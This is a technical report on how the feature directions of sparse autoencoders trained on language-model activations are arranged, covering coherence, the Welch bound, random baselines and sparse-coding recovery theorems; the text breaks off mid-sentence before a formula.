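# The geometry of sparse autoencoder feature directions and the predictions of sparse coding theory

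## Sparse autoencoders, feature directions and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rewrites each snapshot of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the larger network represents, such as the language of a text or an open bracket. The method spread quickly after two papers in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies in language processing alone.

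The geometry of a sparse autoencoder is the arrangement of its feature directions, meaning which nearly coincide, which are at right angles, and how evenly the set covers the space. Sparse coding, an older theory from neuroscience and signal processing, is relevant to this arrangement because it deals with almost the same mathematical problem as sparse autoencoders.

### Activations, neurons and features

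A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. The list for one token at a chosen place in the network is an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They used two small open models, in which $n$ was 512 and 1,024.

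Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is also no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. We could multiply every vector there by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that read the vectors, and the model would compute exactly what it did before, even though the entries would be entirely different.

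Two hypotheses offer a way out, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave both the form in which the field now uses them. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network's activations break down into separately understandable features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature $i$ has direction $g_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, then

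$$x = \sum_i a_i\, g_i .$$

Only this last step is linear. A feature itself ("this text is in French") may be a very complicated function of the input. The best-known evidence for linearity comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The term "true features", applied to a language model, is therefore imprecise too.

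The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to embed five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a feature of strength 1 shows up at strength 0.31 along its two neighbours and at −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes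 the negative readings. The 0.31 remains, but this interference is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the lowest average loss it can reach is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

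### The autoencoder

Suppose both hypotheses hold. Then finding the features means finding a set of directions from which sums with few terms rebuild the activations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with one hidden layer of $F$ units, where $F$ is larger than $n$, often much larger. Its encoder computes a code $z$, a list of $F$ strengths, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

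$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b .$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder matrix, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant offsets, and $D$ is the decoder matrix, with $n$ rows and $F$ columns. Bricken and colleagues used $n = 512$, tried values of $F$ from 512 to 131,072, and trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 16 million hidden units on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

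Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute strengths and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. One loophole needs closing. The autoencoder could shrink the penalty for free by making the columns of $D$ longer and the strengths smaller, so implementations commonly hold each column at length 1.

The decoder's output is $b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder. Researchers take these columns as the feature directions because each hidden unit adds a multiple of its column to the reconstruction, in the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. The rows of the encoder are another candidate. They determine when a unit fires, but when features overlap, a good detector for one feature may have to tilt away from its neighbours and so no longer point along the feature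 itself. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the choice by tying the weights, which forces the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and defined the directions by the decoder, which is now the convention. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the columns "candidate feature directions", a suitably cautious term. It also notes that their order is arbitrary, so the columns of two dictionaries must be matched before they can be compared.

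The two main ways to make the code sparse are an L1 penalty and TopK. The L1 penalty, used in the loss above, penalises the total strength of the code as a proxy for the number of non-zero entries. It also shrinks the strengths of active features. If a single feature of unit length has true strength $a$ and is reconstructed with strength $z$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$, which is below the true strength. In TopK, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which units were active in trained autoencoders and then re-optimising the strengths. On average, the strengths rose in the L1 models but not in the TopK models. A drawback of TopK is that it forces every token to use the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token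 is.

### Sparse coding, and the one structural difference

The idea of learning a set of directions this way comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented, edge-like patterns. Their conjecture was that natural images have sparse structure, so that a small number of elements out of a large stock suffices to describe any one image. With $x$ now standing for an image patch, and leaving out a scaling constant, they minimised

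$$E = \|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} S(z_i),$$

where $S$ charges more for activity spread over many entries than for the same activity concentrated in a few. They tried $|z|$, $\log(1+z^2)$ and $-e^{-z^2}$, with similar results. The first choice gives the L1 loss of a sparse autoencoder, apart from the offset and the autoencoder's ban on negative strengths.

They trained 192 directions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the directions became localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the cells. Principal component analysis, the standard method that requires directions at right angles, does not produce directions like these. When they ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, it recovered those components, including ones that were not at right angles to one another. Their follow-up, *Sparse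 coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), concentrated on the case that matters for superposition, in which the directions outnumber the effective dimensions of the data and so have to overlap.

Their procedure has two loops. The outer loop slowly adjusts $D$ over many images. The inner loop holds $D$ fixed and solves for the best code for one image, letting each strength settle according to

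$$\dot z_i \;\propto\; d_i\cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,z_j \;-\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}S'(z_i).$$

The middle term depends on the geometry of the directions. For directions of unit length, $d_i\cdot d_j$ is their cosine similarity, so each active feature subtracts from the others in proportion to its overlap with them. For example, suppose two directions have cosine similarity 0.6 and the input is exactly the first one. The second direction then has an inner product of 0.6 with the input. This alone would suggest that the second feature is active, but once the first feature becomes active, it accounts for that 0.6 and the second stays at zero.

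An autoencoder computes each code in one pass, with one matrix multiplication and one sparsifying step, using the same weights for all inputs. This limits it to codes that its encoder can produce, whereas sparse coding optimizes the dictionary and each code without that restriction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes the autoencoder as the sparse coding problem with the encoder as an added constraint, which differs between ReLU and TopK. Because of this constraint, the codes can be worse than the best available ones, and theorems about sparse coding do not automatically apply to autoencoders.

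Bricken and colleagues knew this but chose the autoencoder after trying several classic methods. They did so partly for scale and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself could never use, since it also has to work in single passes. This worry is reasonable, but it changes the target from the best sparse description of the data to the best one that a single layer can compute.

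### Why geometry, and three claims about it

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, and good reconstruction is a poor substitute for that check. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space with directions, yet reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured number they could use to judge whether their autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

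By contrast, anyone who downloads the decoder matrix can compute every angle between its columns without running the language model. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports geometric measurements of released dictionaries from five model families, which took seconds per dictionary. However, a dead unit, one that never fires on the data, still has a column and affects the measurements. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units die in some runs. The angles also don't show what a feature means or how often it is active.

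What the angles could reveal depends on which of three claims a reader has in mind.

The *recovery claim* is that if sparse sums of true directions generated the data, and those directions overlap little enough, sparse coding is guaranteed to find them. Theorems of this kind often measure overlap by coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. When there are more directions than dimensions, coherence cannot fall below a floor known as the Welch bound. Early in the autoencoder literature, Cunningham and colleagues cited both theory and experiment for the statement that an L1 penalty can recover the features behind the data. That statement leaves the conditions for recovery implicit.

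The *interference claim* is that a network in superposition spreads its features out so that they interfere with one another as little as possible. It comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The claim is about the language model itself, so its truth doesn't depend on autoencoders.

The *objective claim* is that the training objective constrains the directions, regardless of what produced the data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. These imply that no optimal feature is active only when another feature is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature that is active only when "animal" is, even if the network represents the hierarchy that way. He proves this for codes chosen freely, as in sparse coding, and treats it as an idealised target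 for autoencoders.

If the directions in a trained dictionary are nearly orthogonal, this may reflect how the language model arranges its features (the interference claim), though the autoencoder's training may have produced some or all of this near-orthogonality (the objective claim). The recovery claim can't be used to conclude from this measurement that the dictionary is correct, because its premise is about the overlap between the *true* directions, and only the learned ones were measured.

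## How the arrangement of directions is measured

To measure the geometry of a dictionary, researchers scale every feature direction to length 1 and take the cosine similarity of each pair. The results fill a matrix with $F$ rows and $F$ columns,

$$C = D^{\top}D, \qquad c_{ij} = d_i\cdot d_j ,$$

with 1 all along the diagonal. Mathematicians call it the Gram matrix, though "cosine matrix" is plainer. It holds everything there is to know about the arrangement, because two dictionaries with the same cosine matrix can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole set. But a dictionary of 16,384 directions has about 134 million pairs, so in practice people work with summaries of $C$, and every summary throws something away.

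### Summaries of the cosine matrix

A histogram of the off-diagonal entries discards the least information. Its width shows how far a typical pair is from a right angle. Near-duplicates appear in the right tail and nearly opposite directions in the left. The histogram doesn't show which directions form each pair. About 1,000 close pairs could come from 2,000 directions with one close partner each, or from a single cluster of 45 directions, which form 990 pairs.

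Two averages each reduce the histogram to one number that describes the typical pair. The mean absolute cosine is the average of $|c_{ij}|$ over all pairs; *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) computes it under the name "decoder pairwise cosine similarity". The root-mean-square cosine is the square root of the average of $c_{ij}^2$ and gives large overlaps more weight.

Coherence goes to the other extreme and keeps only the worst pair:

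$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}|c_{ij}| .$$

Because coherence takes the absolute value of each inner product, it measures the smallest angle between the *lines* through the directions, as *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* (2026) points out. This suits classical sparse coding, where strengths may be negative and $d$ and $-d$ are therefore interchangeable. A sparse autoencoder allows only non-negative strengths, so two opposite directions can represent two different features, and a coherence of 1 need not indicate a duplicate. The sign is therefore worth keeping when measuring autoencoder directions.

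The nearest-neighbour similarity of a direction is its highest cosine with any other direction, $s_i=\max_{j\ne i}c_{ij}$. This gives $F$ numbers, one per direction, and their distribution shows how many directions have a near-duplicate. Because the measure compares only pairs, it can miss redundancy that involves more than two directions. Suppose a dictionary contains 25 directions at right angles to one another, plus a 26th that is their sum, scaled to length 1. The 26th has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of the others, yet it is completely redundant because the other 25 can rebuild it exactly.

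Cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function, picks up this kind of crowding. For each direction, add up its $k$ largest absolute cosines, then take the largest total found anywhere in the dictionary:

$$\mu_1(k) = \max_{j}\ \max_{|S|=k,\ j\notin S}\ \sum_{i\in S}|c_{ij}| .$$

With $k=1$, $\mu_1(k)$ is ordinary coherence, and it never exceeds $k\mu$. In the example with 26 directions, $\mu_1(25)$ is at least $25\times0.2=5$. The measure is useful because, as Lu (2026) proves in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, if $\mu_1(k-1)$ is below 1, then any $k$ directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. The directions may still be independent when the value is above 1, because the sum treats all overlaps as if they reinforced one another. Like coherence, $\mu_1(k)$ describes only the most crowded part of the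 dictionary.

The frame operator takes a different view. It is the matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns

$$DD^{\top}=\sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i d_i^{\top},$$

and it describes how the dictionary covers the space. For any unit vector $u$, the number $u^{\top}DD^{\top}u=\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2$ is the total squared overlap of the dictionary with $u$. The eigenvalues of the matrix are these totals along its principal axes. They add up to $F$, and if they are all equal, each is $F/n$ and the dictionary is a tight frame. If the directions crowd into part of the space, a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are small.

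The frame operator and the cosine matrix have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared cosines. *Reframing Neural Networks* (Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021) uses this equality, and the sum is called the frame potential. The root-mean-square cosine therefore gives no information about pairs of directions beyond what the eigenvalues give. It depends only on how evenly the directions cover the space, and it can reach its lowest possible value even in a dictionary full of duplicates.

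All of these measures depend only on the directions. They do not distinguish a pair of features that are always active together from a pair that never are, which effective interference is meant to correct. Leverage, which rates each direction against all the others jointly, is also purely geometric, but this report discusses it with the trained dictionaries on which researchers have used it.

### The Welch bound

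The Welch bound is a lower bound on coherence when $F$ exceeds $n$. Murdock et al. and Lu both give versions of its short proof.

The directions have only $n$ coordinates, so the cosine matrix has rank at most $n$, and at most $n$ of its $F$ eigenvalues differ from zero. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is $F$. Their squares, since $C$ is symmetric, add up to the sum of all its squared entries:

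$$\sum_{i}\lambda_i = F, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^2 = F+\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2 .$$

If $n$ numbers add up to $F$, their squares have the smallest sum when the numbers are all equal to $F/n$, and that sum is $F^2/n$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2\ \ge\ \frac{F^2}{n}-F=\frac{F(F-n)}{n}.$$

There are $F(F-1)$ off-diagonal entries. Dividing by that number gives the lowest possible mean square, and since the largest of a set of numbers is at least their root mean square,

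$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)}} .$$

A matrix with $F$ ones on its diagonal but at most $n < F$ non-zero eigenvalues must have some non-zero entries off the diagonal. As $F$ grows much larger than $n$, the bound rises towards $1/\sqrt n$. *Game of Sloanes* (2019) lists other names for the bound, including the Welch–Rankin bound and the simplex bound.

The proof contains two inequalities, and each can hold with equality. If the dictionary is a tight frame, the eigenvalues are equal and the root-mean-square cosine equals the Welch bound. The coherence equals the bound if and only if the dictionary is a tight frame and all pairs of vectors have the same absolute cosine. A set of unit vectors with both properties is called an equiangular tight frame.

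Three unit vectors at 120° in the plane are the simplest case with more directions than dimensions. Each pair has cosine −1/2, so

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/2 and 0. They sum to 3, and their squares sum to 4.5, which is also the sum of the squared entries, $3+6\times\tfrac14$. With $F=3$ and $n=2$, the bound is $\sqrt{1/(2\cdot2)}=1/2$, which equals the coherence.

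This ideal arrangement alone does not guarantee that features can be recovered from their sum. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the three vectors to represent red, green and blue. Red alone at strength 1/3 lands on the same point of the plane as red at full strength with green and blue at 2/3 each, so a dark red and a salmon pink become indistinguishable. The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can be present at a time.

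The pentagon that the toy network of Elhage and colleagues learned meets only one of the two conditions. For $F=5$ and $n=2$, the Welch bound is 0.61. The pentagon's cosines are 0.31 and −0.81, and their root mean square equals the bound, so the pentagon is a tight frame. But it is not equiangular, and its coherence is 0.81. No five vectors in the plane can reach 0.61, because an equiangular tight frame in $n$ real dimensions can have at most $n(n+1)/2$ members, which is three in the plane. Even within this limit, such a frame may not exist. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) notes that constructions exist for some combinations of $F$ and $n$, that others are provably impossible, and that the general question is open. The lowest achievable coherence for a given dictionary shape may therefore be higher than the Welch bound.

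### A realistic shape

Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. For the model with about two billion parameters, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released dictionaries with between $2^{14}=16{,}384$ and about a million directions. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) records. For the narrowest dictionary, with $n=2{,}304$ and $F=16{,}384$, the Welch bound is

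$$\sqrt{\frac{16{,}384-2{,}304}{2{,}304\times16{,}383}}=\sqrt{\frac{14{,}080}{37{,}746{,}432}}\approx 0.019 .$$

Now compare directions chosen at random, with no training and no data. Because nothing distinguishes one orientation from another, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a second direction is then simply the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is $1/n$. The root-mean-square cosine is

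$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2{,}304}}=\frac1{48}\approx0.021 .$$

So random directions are within 8% of the lowest root-mean-square cosine that any arrangement of this shape could have.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a density proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{n-2}$. In the plane, all angles are equally likely. As $n$ grows, the density concentrates around 90° and approaches a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ radians. It is already close to normal at $n=5$. In 2,304 dimensions the standard deviation is about 1/48 radians, or 1.2 degrees, so about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.4 degrees of a right angle. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the mean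 absolute cosine is about $0.80/48\approx0.017$.

The largest cosine takes one more step. The largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A dictionary has about $F^2/2$ pairs, so $\ln N$ is close to $2\ln F$, and the estimate becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln F}{n}}=2\sqrt{\frac{9.70}{2{,}304}}\approx0.13 .$$

This is the limit that Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove for random directions. They also give the correction terms. If $L$ is the largest absolute cosine, then $n\ln(1-L^2)+4\ln F-\ln\ln F$ settles into a fixed distribution whose median is 2.49. Filling in the numbers,

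$$\ln(1-L^2)=-\frac{38.82-2.27-2.49}{2{,}304}\approx-0.0148,\qquad L\approx0.12 .$$

The closest pair among 134 million is 83 degrees apart. Lu gives a smaller value for the coherence of a random matrix, $\sqrt{2\ln F/n}$, which would be 0.09 here. That is the right scale for the cosine between *one* direction and its nearest neighbour, which is the largest of $F$ numbers, but too low for the largest cosine over all pairs.

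These baselines depend on the dictionary's width and dimension. The following values come from the same calculations for a dictionary 64 times wider and for one of the original width in 512 dimensions.

| $n$ | $F$ | Welch bound | Random: root-mean-square cosine | Random: mean absolute cosine | Random: largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.15 |
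| 512 | 16,384 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.25 |

The mean absolute cosine expected by chance depends strongly on the dimension of the space and hardly at all on the width of the autoencoder. A mean of 0.035 is the chance value in 512 dimensions, but twice the chance value in 2,304 dimensions.

### Why every measurement needs a random control

Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine slightly below 0.02, so a value of 0.02 in a trained dictionary is not evidence that training pushed its directions apart. Almost any large set of directions in a space this big is nearly orthogonal, and near-orthogonality is therefore informative only when compared with a matched random control. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* criticizes earlier work for taking closeness to a Welch-type floor as a sign of efficient arrangement without checking how close an unstructured dictionary of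 the same shape would come.

The eigenvalues of the frame operator can mislead in the same way. In a tight frame of the Gemma Scope shape, every eigenvalue would be $F/n = 16{,}384/2{,}304\approx7.1$. For random directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, puts the eigenvalues between $(\sqrt{F/n}-1)^2$ and $(\sqrt{F/n}+1)^2$, or about 2.8 and 13.4, which is nearly a fivefold spread. A trained dictionary whose eigenvalues ran from 3 to 13 would therefore be far from tight, but its spread would be no wider than chance produces.

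The control is a matrix of the same size, filled with normally distributed random numbers, with each column scaled to length 1. The same measures are then computed for it. One draw is usually enough, because even the largest cosine, the least stable of the measures, would fall between 0.119 and 0.124 in half of all draws for a matrix of the Gemma Scope shape. Cai and colleagues propose using the distribution of angles, or the smallest angle, as a formal test of whether a set of points has no preferred directions. A dictionary that fails the test has some structure, but the test does not identify the source of that structure.

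Random directions are as useful a control for large cosines as for small ones. Cai and Jiang show that the largest cosine between random directions stays away from zero only if the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension. By their formula, it would take about $10^{72}$ random directions in 2,304 dimensions to produce a pair with cosine 0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for such a pair in a trained dictionary.

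Whether near-duplicate directions are detectable depends on the measure. If 1,000 of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are replaced with near-copies of 1,000 others, at cosine 0.9, then 2,000 directions, or 12% of the dictionary, have a near-duplicate. The mean absolute cosine rises only from 0.01662 to 0.01663, because the near-duplicates make up 1,000 of 134 million pairs. The root-mean-square cosine rises from 0.0208 to 0.0210. Coherence rises from 0.12 to 0.9, but a single replacement would have had the same effect. Only the nearest-neighbour similarities reveal how many directions have near-duplicates, since 12% of them are at 0.9 and most of the others are around 0.08.

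Measures of average overlap can miss exact duplicates, as an extreme case based on a construction in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows. Stacking seven copies of the 2,304 coordinate axes gives 16,128 directions. All eigenvalues of the frame operator equal 7, so this is a tight frame, and its root-mean-square cosine equals the Welch bound. The mean absolute cosine is about 0.0004, some 45 times lower than for random directions, so by average overlap this is a far better dictionary than a random one. Yet every direction has six exact duplicates, and no method could work out which of the seven copies had been active. The duplicates do show up in the coherence and in every direction's nearest-neighbour similarity, which all equal 1.

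## Theory: when a sparse code and its dictionary can be recovered

Recovery is impossible when dictionary directions are exact duplicates, as in the last example. It gets easier as the directions move apart, and sparse coding theory gives conditions under which recovery is certain. These conditions depend on whether we know the dictionary and want only the code behind a given activation, or know neither the dictionary nor the codes, as when training a sparse autoencoder.

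### With the dictionary known

Suppose an activation is exactly $x = Dz$, and $k$ of the $F$ strengths in $z$ are not zero. Because $D$ has more columns than rows, infinitely many other codes produce the same $x$. But if

$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

then $z$ is the only one of them with $k$ or fewer active features, and standard algorithms find it. Donoho and Elad published the uniqueness result in 2003, and Tropp the result on algorithms in 2004. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, quote the bound without the factor of one half, which would double the permitted $k$.

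Uniqueness follows because, as the previous section noted, any $2k$ directions are linearly independent if the cumulative coherence $\mu_1(2k-1)$ is below 1. This holds whenever $(2k-1)\mu<1$, which is the condition above rearranged. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, gave the same $x$, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ would map it to zero. Some set of $2k$ directions would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts their independence.

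The best-known algorithm is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction with the largest absolute inner product with $x$, subtracts the best fit, and repeats the step on the remainder. Let $z_1$ be the strength with the largest absolute value. The other $k-1$ active features can each lower the reading along $d_1$ by at most $\mu|z_1|$, so that reading is at least $|z_1|\,(1-(k-1)\mu)$. The reading along an inactive direction is at most $k\mu|z_1|$. The first pick is therefore an active feature if $1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu$, which is again $(2k-1)\mu<1$. The remainder is still a sum of the same $k$ directions, so the argument applies at every step. Basis pursuit, which picks the exact code with the smallest total absolute strength, recovers the code under the same condition.

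For a dictionary of Gemma Scope's shape ($n=2{,}304$, $F=16{,}384$), the guarantee depends heavily on how the directions are arranged. At the Welch bound, $\mu$ is 0.0193 and the condition is $k<26.4$, so the guarantee covers up to 26 active features. For random directions, $\mu$ is about 0.12 and the guarantee covers up to 4 active features. Even one pair of directions with cosine 0.9 tightens the condition to $k<1.06$, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active feature.

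*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) takes a finer condition from Tropp, which replaces coherence with cumulative coherence and requires $\mu_1(k)+\mu_1(k-1)<1$. For a random dictionary of this shape, a rough estimate is that this raises the limit on $k$ from four to five or six.

Autoencoders trained on language models use far more active features than this. Mendoza-Smith's autoencoders had between 16 and 128, mostly 64. Some of them had $F=16{,}384$ and were trained on a model with 2,048 dimensions. For a dictionary of that size, the guarantee would cover at most 24 active features, even if the dictionary reached the Welch bound. Arranging the feature directions more carefully can't close the gap, because the coherence of a wide dictionary can't fall much below $1/\sqrt n$, so the guaranteed $k$ can't get much beyond $\sqrt n/2$.

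### What a failed guarantee means

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may well succeed even when the condition fails. For example, tilting one direction in a random dictionary until it has cosine 0.9 with another lowers the guaranteed $k$ from 4 to 1, but changes nothing for codes that use neither direction.

The bound is also loose because it allows for all $k$ overlaps being as large as the largest one and having the same sign. In a random dictionary in 2,304 dimensions, a typical overlap has magnitude 1/48, and the signs vary. With 64 features active at strength 1, the reading along an inactive direction is a sum of 64 such overlaps. Its standard deviation is $8/48\approx0.17$, while the worst-case bound is $64\times0.12\approx7.7$. Readings along active directions average 1, with about the same standard deviation. Typically the highest of the 16,320 inactive readings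 is around 0.66 and the lowest active one is around 0.61, so keeping the 64 largest readings would usually identify all but one or two of the active features. Matching pursuit should do better, since it subtracts each feature's contribution before choosing the next.

Theorems about random dictionaries confirm that the coherence bound gives a lot away. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite the standard one from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. With high probability, a random dictionary allows accurate recovery as long as

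$$n \ge C\,k\,\ln(F/k),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The permitted $k$ now grows almost in proportion to $n$, where the coherence bound allowed only $\sqrt n$. For $k=64$, the product $k\ln(F/k)$ is 355, and 2,304 is 6.5 times that, so the theorem covers this case if $C$ is below 6.5. Hillar and Sommer leave the constant open. A trained dictionary is not random, of course, so the theorem doesn't certify one.

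The limit on $k$ is much higher still if we require only uniqueness, not a fast algorithm. The exact requirement is the spark condition: no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same activation. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary with $n\ge 2k$ satisfies it. In 2,304 dimensions, $k$ can therefore be as large as 1,152.

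This number has limited practical use. Deciding whether a particular dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general test. The condition also assumes exact data. Two unit directions with cosine 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45, so if the reconstruction error is larger than that, we may be unable to tell which of the two was active at strength 1, even though the exact code is unique.

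### With the dictionary unknown

When the dictionary is also unknown, the data cannot determine the order or scale of its directions. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine everything else about it.

Hillar and Sommer assume that the data are exactly $x=Dz$, that $D$ satisfies the spark condition, that each code has at most $k$ active features, and that there are enough samples from every combination of $k$ features. They conclude that any dictionary of the same size that also reproduces the data with $k$ active features per sample must equal $D$, up to the order and scale of the features. This holds even if the other dictionary does not satisfy the spark condition, and whichever algorithm found it.

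The idea is easiest to see for $k=2$. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 fill a plane. Suppose another dictionary also represents each of these points using two of its directions. It has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough points, some pair must represent two linearly independent points and therefore span the same plane. The same holds for the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet in a single line along the direction of feature 1, so the other dictionary must also contain that direction. The general proof extends this to larger $k$ with a combinatorial lemma.

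The number of samples needed depends on $k$. With randomly drawn strengths, $k+1$ samples per combination suffice. For $F=16{,}384$ and $k=2$, that is about 400 million samples in total, fewer than Bricken and colleagues used. For $k=64$, it is about $10^{182}$. Like the coherence condition, this number is only sufficient, so recovery may be possible with fewer samples, but the theorem does not guarantee it for any real training run at that sparsity.

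Garfinkle and Hillar relax several of the assumptions. If the rival dictionary reproduces every sample to within a small error, its directions match the true ones to within a constant times that error. The data also need not include every combination of features, as long as, for each feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common. In one of their examples, the last of six directions is the sum of three others. This breaks the spark condition for $k=2$, but the dictionary can still be recovered if the data contain only neighbouring pairs of features.

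The requirement on combinations is the one I would expect language to break.

If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, every combination that contains "dog" also contains "animal", and the theorem no longer applies to "dog". Each surplus direction in the learned dictionary can also remove the guarantee for at least one true feature, and no guarantee remains once the learned dictionary is twice the true size. Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to choose the dictionary size $F$ without knowing the true number of features.

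The theorem also requires errors small enough that no two features could be confused. But on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Mendoza-Smith's ordinary autoencoder left an error about 34% as long as the activation.

Under these theorems, the learned directions equal the true ones, which need not be evenly spread. If two true directions have cosine 0.9, a correct dictionary must contain a pair with cosine 0.9. Recovery is still possible with close pairs, but it is more fragile because the permitted error shrinks as directions approach each other. A dictionary's appearance can also reveal little about whether the codes are correct. Hillar and Sommer used a random linear map to halve the dimension of some image patches, and sparse coding then produced directions that looked random. Correlating the codes with the original patches still brought back the familiar edge-like patterns, which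 showed that the codes were correct.

### What carries over to autoencoders

The theorems so far let the codes take any value, whereas an autoencoder has to compute them in one pass. Makhzani and Frey, whose autoencoder is the forerunner of TopK, worked out when one pass is enough to find the active features. Their encoder is the transpose of the decoder and keeps the $k$ largest entries of $D^{\top}x$. If the active strengths run from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$, it picks the right features whenever

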